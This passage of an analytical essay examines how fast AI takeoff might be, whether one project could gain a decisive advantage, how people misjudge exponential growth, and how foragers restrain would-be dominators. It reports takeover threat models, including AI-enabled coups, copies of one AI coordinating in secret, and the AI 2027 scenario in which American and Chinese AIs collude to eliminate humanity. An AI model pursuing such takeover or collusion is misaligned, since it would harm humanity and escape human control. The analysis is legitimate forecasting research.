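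This disagreement matters for where AI takes off as well as how fast. If AI has to practise in hospitals and factories, the leading project needs customers across the economy, and other firms will learn alongside it. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, and a "full-stack" explosion, which also involves producing the chips, to spread power across many countries and industries.

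### Why the first project might stay first

Fast progress does not produce a single winner if everyone shares in it. In 2013, Yudkowsky asked why the most advanced country doesn't move ever further ahead of the others if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was then growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia's at about 3 percent, because China could easily adopt what others had already worked out. Chimpanzees, by contrast, could not adopt genes from the ancestors of humans, so those ancestors pulled steadily away from them.

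Whether AI projects will behave more like countries or like species depends on several conditions. Yudkowsky thought a single winner most likely if there were few leading projects, they kept their research secret, their systems were too different to exchange improvements, and abilities rose steeply near the end. A seven-day lead could then put one project far ahead. At the opposite extreme, many similar AIs would trade improvements freely, and each would gain more from selling a discovery than from keeping it secret.

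He leaned towards a single winner mainly because he expected very high returns. In his deliberately absurd example, if a trick delivered superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, there would be one winner under almost any other conditions, because nobody else would find the trick in those five seconds. He gave less weight to the incompatibility of different AI systems. On that point he had already moved some way towards Hanson, because chess programs improved faster when programmers shared their code. That adjustment was sensible, since most leading language models now use versions of the same design, the Transformer.

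Bostrom gave further reasons in *Superintelligence* for expecting the leader to stay ahead. He called the point at which an AI contributes more to its own improvement than outsiders do the *crossover*. After that point, the leader no longer depends on ideas that its rivals can also use. Copies of one AI might share goals, which would let them keep secrets and coordinate better than human employees. A leader could also use its abilities to hold back its competitors. Governments with a large advantage have sometimes hesitated to press it, partly out of an aversion to risk that an AI might not share.

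The advantage a leading project would need depends on its starting size. In the comments on a reading-group post by Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, participants discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the world. Christiano remarked that even this would leave it with a modest share of total output. A gain of that size would bring the team to 10 trillion dollars, or roughly an eighth of world output at the time. A project that started with 100 billion dollars would need only a hundredfold gain to reach the same size.

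Another commenter replied that a project could gain control without producing most of the world's goods, for instance by overpowering the world's armies or by stealing. Christiano thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with robbing everyone else. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson and two colleagues argue that a very small group could instead take over a state by replacing officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to the group. But a coup would give the group control of only one country, and a decisive strategic advantage requires control of the others too.

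Christiano, who argues for a slow takeoff, agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would tend to give someone a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the changes surprised most of the world, but he doubted that they would be that fast.

### Why a gradual takeoff could still favour one leader

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, questioned whether the changes need to be sudden. In a 2019 post, "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage", he argued that even if takeoff lasts for years, the same lead in time becomes a much larger lead in technology as progress speeds up. A rival that follows the leader's path three months behind always lacks whatever the leader achieved in the last three months. If progress is ten times faster than usual, that gap equals thirty months of progress at the ordinary pace.

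The tenfold figure is illustrative, but researchers consider it. Davidson suggests that once a company's AIs could make as much research progress alone as its human researchers could alone, the two together might make perhaps ten times as much as the humans alone.

The calculation depends on the rival staying three months behind on the calendar. In the table below, the leader's research becomes ten times faster on the day its AI reaches some threshold. On that day, the rival is three months of ordinary progress short of the threshold. The figures show how far past the threshold each project is three months later, measured in months of ordinary progress.

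| What the rival can do | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at the ordinary pace until it reaches the threshold itself | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Work five times faster at once, with tools just short of the threshold | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Buy full use of the leader's AI from the first day | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Steal the leader's AI after one month, but run it at half the leader's speed for lack of chips | 30 | 20 | 10, and growing |

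Kokotajlo's thirty months appear only in the top row, where the rival gets no help from AI until it has built its own system. The row below is closer to a gradual takeoff, because a rival slightly behind would have AI that is only slightly worse. The more smoothly AI's usefulness for research rises, the more rivals speed up before they reach the leader's position, and the more their delay in calendar time shrinks. If the rival can buy the leader's AI, the technology gap does not widen, and the rival covers it in about nine days at the new pace.

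Kokotajlo and four co-authors illustrated a version of this argument in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025. In it, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to automate first its programming and then its research, until its software advances about fifty times as fast as it would with humans alone. A Chinese rival steals one of its models but has less computing power and remains about two months behind. At fifty times the old pace, OpenBrain makes more than eight years of ordinary software progress in two months.

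Even so, no single project in *AI 2027* ends up defeating all the others. In the ending where nobody slows down, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal with each other and get rid of humanity. The scenario is therefore a better example of a fast takeoff in very few places than of a strictly local one.

Kokotajlo and his coauthors have kept revising when they expect such events to start. In 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder, its milestone for the full automation of coding, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An earlier start is weak evidence about whether one company would win.

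### Leaks, suppliers and rivals who speed up too

Hanson's objection that improvements would help the whole world is strongest before the crossover. As Grace observed in her reading group, if most of an AI's improvement still comes from outside the project at that stage, the rest of the world is probably improving about as fast. The leader would then reach the crossover with rivals close behind. Anyone who expects a local takeoff therefore has to show that the pace changes sharply afterwards, or that the leader can shut its rivals out.

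Secrecy might become easier as AI takes over research, since there would be fewer employees to change jobs or talk to friends. A laboratory could also keep its best model for internal use, so that rivals could not rent it or train their own systems on its answers. Hanson pointed to the lost sales, but Yudkowsky thought a sufficiently powerful discovery would be worth more to its owner than any buyer could offer. That is true if the owner can benefit from the discovery within days. A company that needs several more years of investors' money and electricity has to sell something in the meantime, and its customers and competitors learn from what it sells.

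Theft is harder to rule out, and a single theft can erase a lead that took months to build. But stealing a model doesn't give the thief the computers to run it on, which is why the gap opens again in the last row of the table. Avi Parrack of Forethought similarly argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than being a few months ahead, because automated research turns computing power into faster progress and more AI workers.

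The leading project also depends on chip manufacturers, many of which supply its rivals too. These manufacturers gain from having several customers and could refuse to supply one that became threatening. A software explosion would reduce this dependence, since it would run on chips the project already had. This also partly answers Hanson's worry about self-sufficient tribes, because the project would have to manage without the outside world only while the explosion lasted. If experiments turn out to need ever more chips, the project would again depend on its suppliers.

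### What survives without intuitions about powerful individuals

The argument does not depend on a forecaster's instinct for spotting upstarts or admiration for lone inventors. The claim that AI can do AI research is about which tasks a machine can perform. The claim that progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 is arithmetic, and researchers can try to measure *r*. Kokotajlo's multiplication holds for two countries, or two companies of a thousand people each, as well as for two ambitious individuals.

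In Forethought's software model, progress could also come from a very large number of AI workers making thousands of small improvements, rather than from one heroic inventor. Vinding says innovation usually happens through many small improvements, although in this case all the workers would work for one owner. Yudkowsky's most extreme local scenario instead begins with a basic improvement that one project finds and does not share, so someone who overrates solitary breakthroughs might find it too plausible.

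Forecasters rely more on intuition when judging whether the leader would keep its gains, because they have to estimate how well a company can guard secrets, how soon its rivals would notice and whether governments would step in. Someone who pictures the leader as a single cunning agent may forget that it answers to a board, rents property from others and employs people with friends at other laboratories.

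The step from a technological lead to control of the world is the most open to bias. The software model estimates a quantity of AI labour or a number of months of progress, but not how much power over armies and governments thirty months of progress would bring. A forecaster has to estimate that separately, and also has to assume that the project would act as a unit and that everyone else would fail to unite against it. These are judgments about dominance and resistance, where Vinding suspects that human instincts are least neutral.

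## The argument that people underestimate fast change

A forecaster with no feelings about dominance or genius could still misjudge takeoff by misjudging how quickly things grow. Some writers think people are more likely to dismiss a rapid takeoff than to get carried away by the idea, because people judge compound growth poorly, exaggerate the differences between people's minds, and assume that next year will look much like this one. The claim about compound growth is the best supported of the three, and psychologists have studied this error for fifty years.

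### How people misjudge compound growth

Suppose an index stands at 3, then 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. Each figure is roughly 2.7 times the one before. If the pattern continues, the index will reach 22,026 five years later, but most people guess far lower. This tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage is called *exponential growth bias*.

The example comes from *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977), which also summarises experiments that Wagenaar and Sagaria published in 1975. People in those experiments saw a growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and continued it by intuition. A simple model fitted their answers well: when a series grows by a factor of e^*b* each year, people continue it as though the factor were α × e^(β*b*). Perfect extrapolation would make α and β both equal to 1. For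 most people β was about 0.20 with numbers and 0.04 with graphs, so they accounted for about a fifth of the exponent at best.

In the series above, *b* is 1. A person with a β of 0.20 and an α of 1 multiplies by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72, and arrives at about 403, less than 2 percent of the right answer. People who did better mostly had a higher α, which means they guessed large numbers whatever the growth rate.

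A low guess could also reflect a sensible doubt that the growth will last. McKenzie and Liersch, in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), removed that doubt by giving 99 students everything they needed to calculate the growth. In one question, students estimated how much money they would have after depositing $400 a month for 40 years at 10 percent yearly interest. The median guess was $223,000, about $2.2 million too low. Students with calculators did no better, because most added up the deposits and added 10 percent once.

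Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, looked for the bias in real finances using American surveys from the 1970s and 1980s. The surveys asked people how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and then what interest rate that total implied. Someone who said $1,200 might answer 20 percent. The true rate is about 35 percent, because the borrower pays off part of the loan every month and so owes much less than $1,000 for most of the year. About 98 percent of respondents underestimated the rate, and households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less. McKenzie and Liersch point out that forgetting that the loan shrinks is a different mistake from overlooking compound growth, so the 98 percent figure probably overstates how common exponential growth bias is. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias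 and Lifecycle Consumption*, tested a representative sample of Americans and classed about a third as fully biased.

People underestimated exponential growth early in the coronavirus pandemic, when the error mattered immediately. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports a survey from March 2020, when American cases were doubling about every three days. Americans were asked to estimate the number of cases on each of the previous five days, and on average they understated the growth by 45.7 percent. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they had pictured something close to a straight line.

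In another of their experiments, participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number of cases 15 days ahead. Some made the prediction in a single step. Others worked in five three-day steps, and this group's final estimates were 173 percent higher and its members supported social distancing more strongly.

Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated this experiment with 124 German students, most of whom had recently studied mathematics at school and seen months of news about doubling times. The students read that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on March 22 and 50,000 on March 25, then estimated the figure for April 9. Those who got a hint to double the number every three days, and space to write down the steps, gave estimates 142 percent higher on average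 than those who did not. The replication matters because Jäckle and Ettensperger suspected that 10 to 15 percent of the original online participants had answered carelessly, which would have inflated the averages.

Five more doublings would have taken 50,000 infections to 1.6 million, but the United States had confirmed fewer than half a million by April 9 because the spread slowed. The experimenters tested whether people could extend a curve, and someone who does that perfectly will still be wrong when the growth stops. Much of the disagreement about takeoff is over whether the curve will continue.

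### Whether the bias affects AI forecasters

Professional AI forecasters usually describe growth in doubling times and plot it on logarithmic charts, where steady compound growth appears as a straight line. They rarely extend a series of numbers by eye. Doubling times and logarithmic charts both reduce the bias. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) asked people to predict the number of cases in an epidemic. The right answer was about a million. The median answer was 15,000 among people told that cases grew by 26 percent a day, and 256,000 among people told that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler and colleagues (2021) found that people badly underestimated an epidemic on an ordinary chart but came close to the right figure on a logarithmic one.

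Knowing about the bias helps less. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80 percent of participants expected others to underestimate the number of cases, and then underestimated it themselves.

So exponential growth bias is probably weaker among specialists than among the ministers, journalists and voters who would have to respond to a takeoff. But specialists can also go wrong by extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which represents a constant growth rate. People who argue for a very fast takeoff expect the growth rate itself to rise. In the software model where the first doubling of efficiency lasts six months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings would produce about a thousandfold gain in just under 20 months. Someone who assumed that every doubling would take six months would expect roughly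 a tenfold gain in that time. If each doubling took longer than the last, the same straight line would overestimate the gain. None of these experiments tested how well people anticipate growth that speeds up.

### The distance between a dull and a brilliant human

Yudkowsky's best-known argument about misjudged speed is that people measure intelligence on too narrow a scale. In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he argued that people place the "village idiot" and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale, though the two would be almost the same point on a scale that included every possible mind. Bostrom repeated the argument in *Superintelligence*.

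The argument rests partly on biology. All healthy humans have brains of the same basic design, and nearly all learn to talk, plan and use tools in ways that no chimpanzee does. People overlook what they have in common because they only need to compare themselves with one another. A machine that could do everything a dull person can do would therefore already have most of what it needs to match a brilliant one.

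Suppose a machine starts at zero and gains one point of ability a month, and that a dull person stands at 100 and a brilliant one at 103. The machine spends more than eight years below every human, and observers get used to thinking of it as stupid. It then goes from the dull person's level to the brilliant person's in three months. An observer who had placed the brilliant person at 200 would have expected that to take another eight years, so the machine would seem to have made a sudden leap even though it improved at a constant rate.

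Chess fits this view poorly. Programs took decades to go from beating beginners to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A defender can reply that a grandmaster differs from a beginner mainly in years of practice, and that Yudkowsky meant general ability. But the skills that matter most in a takeoff, which are research, engineering and persuasion, also take years of practice. General ability also has no agreed unit, so it is hard to say how close together two people are.

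Even if Yudkowsky is right about the scale, takeoff could still be slow, because machines would have to improve well beyond the human range to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence stood at 500 points, the machine in the example would need another 33 years to get there. The argument is a good reason to expect little warning before machines overtake people, but a forecast of a fast takeoff also depends on the feedback loop that Good described.

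### Expecting normal life to continue

Disaster researchers use the term *normalcy bias* for the tendency to assume that conditions will stay roughly as they are, despite signs that they won't. People who smell smoke may finish their meal before they leave the building. In the case of AI, the worry is that people will find a world in which machines do most of the research too strange to take seriously, whatever the evidence for it.

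In *Our Evolutionary Blindness to the AI Revolution* (2026), a Psychology Today column, Mike Brooks offers an evolutionary explanation for why people underestimate fast change. He argues that human brains evolved to notice immediate threats, such as a snake or an angry face, and that exponential change and systemic risks are effectively invisible to them. People then assume, he says, that what they can't imagine is impossible. He thinks decades of films and novels about dangerous AI have not helped, because people can't really know some things until they experience them.

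His main example is Moltbook, a platform where 1.5 million AI agents had appeared to post, argue and found a religion. He writes that most people had no idea it was happening. But he also reports that a security investigation traced the agents to about 17,000 humans, who controlled 88 each on average. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had called the site the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, and also a dumpster fire. At least some observers quickly saw signs of a takeoff in activity that came partly from people running bots.

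The experiments also don't establish the evolutionary explanation. They show that people misjudge compound growth, but a lack of practice could produce the same errors. The bias is not very deep, since Lammers and colleagues partly corrected it with three sentences of instruction. They also cite earlier work suggesting that Israelis who had lived through hyperinflation in the early 1980s were easier to correct.

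Brooks and Vinding both appeal to the conditions in which humans evolved, and their claims are compatible. If evolution made people alert to threats from individuals, such as an angry face, and inattentive to gradual, impersonal processes, they would worry about a single AI seizing power and overlook drastic change in the economy.

### How forecasters have done on AI

Actual forecasts are better evidence of people's errors than evolutionary stories about life on the savannah. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion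 Tournament* compares those answers with the forecasts.

Both groups underestimated AI. The table below shows the probability each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred, using figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025).

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
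| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Events given a 25 percent chance should happen a quarter of the time, so the experts did not do badly on any one question. The superforecasters' numbers look much worse. Their probabilities imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four outcomes happening, but only if the outcomes were independent. The outcomes were closely related, since language models that improve faster than expected will do better on every test, so it is more accurate to count one large surprise than four.

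Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite error about green technology, expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. If people generally underestimated fast change, these forecasts should have been too low as well. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Their better result on AI may therefore owe as much to optimism about technology as to insight.

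Forecasters have also overestimated the speed of AI progress, as Good did. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. People who understand exponential growth well can still expect change to come sooner than it does.

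In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, or another that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Normalcy bias may persist because expecting little change is usually right, but that doesn't help in the rare cases when it is wrong.

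These results are stronger evidence about the pace of AI before takeoff than about takeoff itself. A model can win a mathematics medal years earlier than expected and still improve gradually after it reaches human level. The correlations between accuracy on the short-run questions and views of long-term danger were also all close to zero. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent.

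### Why these biases say little about a single winner

Underestimating growth does not usually distort a forecast of who will come out ahead. If every laboratory doubles its output twice as often as people expect, they all reach advanced AI sooner than forecast, and their relative positions stay the same.

The exception is a race in which growth rates differ. Suppose two equal projects start together, and one doubles its capability every three months and the other every four. After four years the first has doubled 16 times and the second 12 times, so the first is 16 times as capable. Someone who assumes linear growth would expect a much smaller gap, and might therefore underrate the chance of a single winner. But exponential growth bias has no bearing on whether one project could keep growing faster than its rivals, which depends on leaks, chips and secrecy.

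Normalcy bias more directly affects forecasts of where AI will take off. No single organisation has ever controlled the world, so people who expect normal conditions to continue are likely to doubt that one soon will. Here the bias works against the instincts that Vinding describes, and nobody has measured which is stronger.

The table below uses invented numbers for a forecaster who underestimates the speed of takeoff and overestimates the chance of a single winner. The forecaster halves the true probability of a fast takeoff, from 50 to 25 percent, and doubles the probability that a takeoff is local, whether it is fast or slow.

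| Scenario | True probability | Forecast with both biases |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and local | 10% | 10% |
| Fast and worldwide | 40% | 15% |
| Slow and local | 5% | 15% |
| Slow and worldwide | 45% | 60% |

The two errors cancel exactly for the fast local takeoff, the scenario that Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about. Anyone who checked only that forecast would conclude that the forecaster had no bias. The largest error is in the fast worldwide scenario, to which the forecaster gives a 15 percent probability instead of 40 percent.

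## Do people have an evolved alertness to individuals who gather power?

Christopher Boehm, whose work inspired Vinding's idea about upstarts, collected a good deal of evidence that foragers join forces against people who try to dominate them. This evidence gives only weak support to the idea that people have an inborn alertness to such individuals, and even weaker support to the idea that this alertness biases forecasts about machines.

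### How the weak dominate the strong

Chimpanzees and gorillas live in groups where a few individuals bully the rest. People in chiefdoms and kingdoms have often lived in much the same way, but nomadic foragers mostly have not. In 1991 the anthropologist Bruce Knauft described the history of human hierarchy as U-shaped, high among our ape ancestors, low during the long period when everyone foraged, and high again after farming began. The quick return of hierarchy was a puzzle, because it should have taken longer if humans had really lost their inclination toward it.

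Boehm (1999) argues in *Hierarchy in the Forest* that foragers are as inclined to dominate as anyone else, but also hate being dominated. Most of them would lose a fight with the strongest man in camp, so they act together. Boehm calls the result a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which "the weak combine forces to actively dominate the strong". In his view, the same human nature can produce either despotism or equality, depending on who has more allies.

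In a Harvard library in 1981 and 1982, Boehm read accounts of hundreds of small societies, looking for cases in which ordinary members had punished someone for bossiness or bullying. As a check, he also looked for small societies controlled by powerful individuals. Ethnographers seldom wrote about such things, so he took evidence wherever he found it rather than drawing a systematic sample. His survey shows that people on several continents have restrained would-be dominators, but it cannot show how often people try to do this or how often they fail.

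Groups first try to restrain a leader with criticism and ridicule. If those don't work, people may ignore his instructions, move away from him, replace him or drive him out. *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, Barclay and colleagues, 1993) also describes killings. The Iliaura of Australia got rid of a quarrelsome man with a reputation for strong magic by handing him over to a neighbouring people's vengeance party. In South America, a Yaruro "chief" was killed for making his own deals with outsiders. Boehm left out the killing of supposed sorcerers among the Gebusi of New Guinea because Knauft, who had studied the Gebusi, doubted that they were consciously targeting aggressive people.

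Foragers watch their leaders especially closely. A skilled hunter or persuasive speaker is useful to the group but could use the same talents to control it. Boehm found that people wanted leaders to be generous, modest and even-tempered, and that among the !Kung of the Kalahari, arrogance disqualified a person from leading.

### How equal foragers are, and for how long they have been

Later researchers have tested parts of this picture more systematically. Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Fiercely Egalitarian*, searched a large database of ethnographies for passages about leadership, status, wealth and social control in African forager societies. They found 666 paragraphs on four groups: the Hadza, the Mbuti, the San (who include the !Kung) and the Okiek. After discarding 123 paragraphs that mentioned nothing relevant, they sorted the rest by six mechanisms that help to keep people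 equal:

- moving freely between camps
- open access to land, materials and skills
- sharing food and possessions
- leaders who cannot give orders
- group decisions by consensus
- social pressure against showing off and bossiness

The last of these comes closest to what Boehm described. It appears in 72 percent of the Mbuti paragraphs, 48 percent of the Hadza ones, 45 percent of the San ones and 30 percent of the Okiek ones, though these figures partly reflect what interested the ethnographers. The !Kung use their word for "chief" to mock people, and a !Kung hunter may stop hunting for a while after a run of success so that other men can get the attention.

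Several of the other mechanisms would keep foragers equal even if nobody were watching for upstarts. People who carry everything they own can't accumulate much, and a bully can't rule neighbours who can pack up and leave. Equality among foragers is therefore only partial evidence of vigilance.

The Okiek, who inherit beehives and livestock and whose lineages hold rights to what the land produces, had fewer ways of keeping individuals from rising above the rest than the other three groups. Some !Kung communities that settled in one place also developed central leaders and differences in wealth. Because the settled and nomadic !Kung are the same people, the change must have come from their circumstances. If humans have an evolved tendency to resist upstarts, it depends heavily on how they live.

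Thomson and colleagues studied African foragers because these groups were among the most consistently egalitarian, so their findings explain how unusually equal foragers stay equal. They had first run a trial search covering foragers worldwide. In the first 400 paragraphs they coded, hierarchy came up more often than equality, though they caution that their search terms may have skewed this result.

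Even those foragers are unequal in many respects. *Egalitarianism is not Equality* (Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden, 2025) documents inequality in seven areas of life in supposedly egalitarian societies, including leadership, gender, age, property and reproduction. A reader of the blog Overcoming Bias had raised a similar objection to a post praising Boehm's book. The reader described Aboriginal Australian elders who controlled the marriages of young women and had young men speared for affairs with them.

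Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden attribute the equality that does exist to self-interest. People demand a share of the meat because they want to eat, and they walk away from a bossy neighbour because they dislike taking orders. If most people can protect their own food, status and freedom, the group ends up fairly equal even if nobody cares about equality for its own sake. This is compatible with much of what Boehm wrote, since he also emphasised the love of personal freedom. But people guarding their own freedom need to notice only those who threaten it. They might react strongly to a man who orders them about and hardly at all to one gaining power over strangers.

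Boehm also assumed that humans were egalitarian for thousands of generations before hierarchical societies appeared. Singh and Glowacki (2022) dispute this in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, arguing that some people in that period lived in large, settled communities with inherited rank. They say modern foragers are a poor guide to the past, partly because farmers and states have changed them. The Mbuti, for example, got an estimated 60 percent of their calories by trading with farmers. The !Kung seem to have lost much of their leadership after herders moved into their lands in the 1920s. An account from 1928 describes a !Kung leader as having "considerable influence", but an anthropologist who visited in the 1950s found leaders with no power to compel anyone. So some of the equality the !Kung are famous for may be recent.

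The evidence for ancient hierarchy is indirect. Settled and unequal forager societies tend to develop where food is plentiful and predictable, as on some coasts, and people were already using such places at least 120,000 years ago. This suggests that the conditions for hierarchy existed then, but it doesn't prove that any group had hereditary rank.

If some early human societies were egalitarian and others ranked, that would weaken Boehm's history more than it would weaken the idea of an evolved interest in power. People in a ranked society also benefit from noticing early who is gaining power. Where nobody can stop the upstart, they may benefit more from becoming early supporters than from resisting.

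### From a behaviour to a mental mechanism

Levelling does not require a specialised part of the mind. It could come from resentment of bullies, an ability to talk and plan together, and moral rules that children learn from adults, all of which also serve other purposes. Workers, for example, can form a union without having an instinct for unions. Boehm himself gave a large role to foragers' shared values, which he treated as a deliberate guide to action.

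Boehm did think that evolution played a part. In one account he attributes the vigilance of groups to "behavioural dispositions", and in his book he suggests that the apes humans descend from had already formed alliances against bullies. But the book's most ambitious evolutionary claim is about altruism, which he thought could have spread because levelling kept selfish individuals in check. Reviewing the book for American Scientist (2000), the biologist Ryan Earley found this argument convincing but in need of further debate. Even if the argument is right, it would explain why people are generous, which doesn't require them to be good at spotting upstarts.

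Better evidence for an inborn mechanism would be a response that appears early in life, before children have had much chance to learn it. Psychologists have found several early responses to *dominance*, which is rank that depends on force or threats. Another route to high rank is *prestige*, which people grant willingly to those with useful knowledge or skills. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in Humans*, report that babies of six to ten months already use size and strength to predict who will give way. Before their first birthday, babies also seem to work out that if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A will dominate C. (Henrich is the same researcher whose work Vinding used for the individualism bias.)

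Zeng and colleagues think this ability probably has a genetic basis that humans share with other primates. If so, it is much older than human foraging bands and evolved among animals whose hierarchies were often steep. It also concerns existing rank, but an upstart's rank is about to change. Babies expect a past winner to win again. An adult who kept that expectation would be slow to believe that a small AI project could overtake the powers that now run the world.

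Adults pay extra attention to dominant people and also to prestigious ones, whom they want to learn from. Someone who closely follows the news about a leading AI company might fear it, admire it or hope to work there, so their attention alone is poor evidence that they are suspicious of it.

### When babies expect the impossible to win

*Preverbal infants expect agents exhibiting counterintuitive capacities to gain access* (Meng, Nakawake and colleagues, 2021) bears on the weakest step in Vinding's argument, the move from watching for upstarts to expecting them to succeed, though only in infants. Babies aged 12 to 16 months watched cartoons. In the first experiment, one character reached a reward by walking down into a valley and up the other side, while another floated straight across. The two then competed for a single reward, and one backed down.

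The babies looked at the screen for an average of 23.0 seconds after the walker won and 15.7 seconds after the floater won. Psychologists treat longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the babies seem to have expected the floater to win. In another experiment, one character climbed over two bumps while the other vanished in front of each bump and reappeared behind it. The babies looked for 19.9 seconds when the climber won and 14.5 seconds when the teleporter won.

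The floater and the teleporter had also reached their rewards more efficiently, so the researchers checked whether efficiency alone could explain the results. They gave the floater a bridge to walk on and put screens in front of the bumps so that the teleporter seemed to pass behind the screens normally. The differences disappeared. But each experiment had only 24 babies, and the contrast between the floating and bridge versions narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

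These experiments come closest to showing that people expect an agent with mysterious powers to win. An AI that solves problems by methods nobody can follow may resemble the floating character. But the cartoons showed only two characters competing for one prize, with no bystanders. The researchers also cite earlier work in which babies of six to nine months used the number of allies on each side to predict who would yield. In a local takeoff, one AI would face billions of people who could ally against it, and these experiments don't show whether even babies would give more weight to its powers or to their numbers.

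### Why frightened people may want a dominant leader

Danger often increases people's support for strong leaders, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had a fixed instinct to oppose anyone powerful. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* (Ronay, 2025) reviews research in which conflict between groups increased support for dominant leaders, including experiments that presented participants with scenarios of terrorist attacks or civil conflict. *Risk-taking influences perceived dominance, prestige, and leadership endorsement in Japanese adults* cites research suggesting that this happens because followers think such leaders can punish free-riders and defeat rival groups.

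The evidence on economic hardship is less clear. Earlier researchers linked economic uncertainty to a preference for dominant leaders, but *When do people prefer dominant over prestigious political leaders?* reports that the same measures of uncertainty also predicted a preference for prestigious leaders. People who are worried about money may want someone to take charge, whichever type of leader that is.

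An American who sees AI development as a race against China might therefore welcome one powerful American project, while someone who sees the same project as a threat to everybody might want to stop it. Both reactions fit the research on dominance. But these studies measured which leaders people wanted, not what people thought would happen, so they don't show how likely either person would think the project was to succeed.

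### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

*Error management* is the theory that evolved judgments lean towards whichever error was less harmful in the past. According to Ronay, it predicts a bias when a decision repeatedly affected people's reproductive success, they had to make it with uncertain information, and one kind of mistake was consistently more harmful than the other. Ronay uses the theory to explain overconfidence, but a forager's judgment about whether a neighbour was planning to take over could plausibly have met the same conditions.

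Suppose a man has started keeping more meat than his share, and the probability that he means to dominate the group is *p*. If the others confront him and he is harmless, they pay the cost of a false alarm, C(false alarm). They might offend a good hunter, for example. If they do nothing and he really is an upstart, they pay the cost of a miss, C(miss). Assuming that a confrontation would stop a real upstart, it is worthwhile when

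*p* × C(miss) > (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm),

which is the same as

*p* > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)].

If a miss does twenty times as much harm as a false alarm, the group should confront the man when the probability that he is guilty exceeds 1/21, or about 5 percent, which can mean confronting him when he is probably innocent.

The threshold also depends on what the group plans to do to him. The harm figures in the table below are invented, and a miss always counts as 20.

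| Response | Cost if the man is harmless | Probability above which it beats doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ridicule | 1 | 5% |
| Exile | 10 | 33% |
| Killing | 30 | 60% |

This fits the range of punishments that Boehm found, in which people mock one another readily and kill rarely. But nobody can predict the size of a bias from the theory alone, because it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Where clans feud, for example, killing the wrong man can start a war with his relatives, so the threshold for killing should be higher. Nobody has figures for the harm that mistakes did to our ancestors, so researchers can't predict how easily our ancestors took alarm.

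People can have a low threshold for action without holding a mistaken belief, just as they insure their houses without expecting them to burn down. Suppose each of 100 men has a 10 percent chance of being an upstart, and that confronting a harmless man does 1 unit of harm while ignoring an upstart does 20. Confronting all of them would do about 90 units of harm, and ignoring all of them about 200. The group does better by confronting everyone, even if its members know that about nine in ten of the men are harmless.

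Evolution could also have produced the same behaviour by distorting people's beliefs. Suppose people confront a man only when they think he is more likely than not to be an upstart. To act when the true probability is 1 in 21, they would have to overestimate the odds by a factor of 20, so that odds of 1 to 20 seemed even. An anthropologist watching the camp could not tell this group from the one that judges the odds correctly and acts early.

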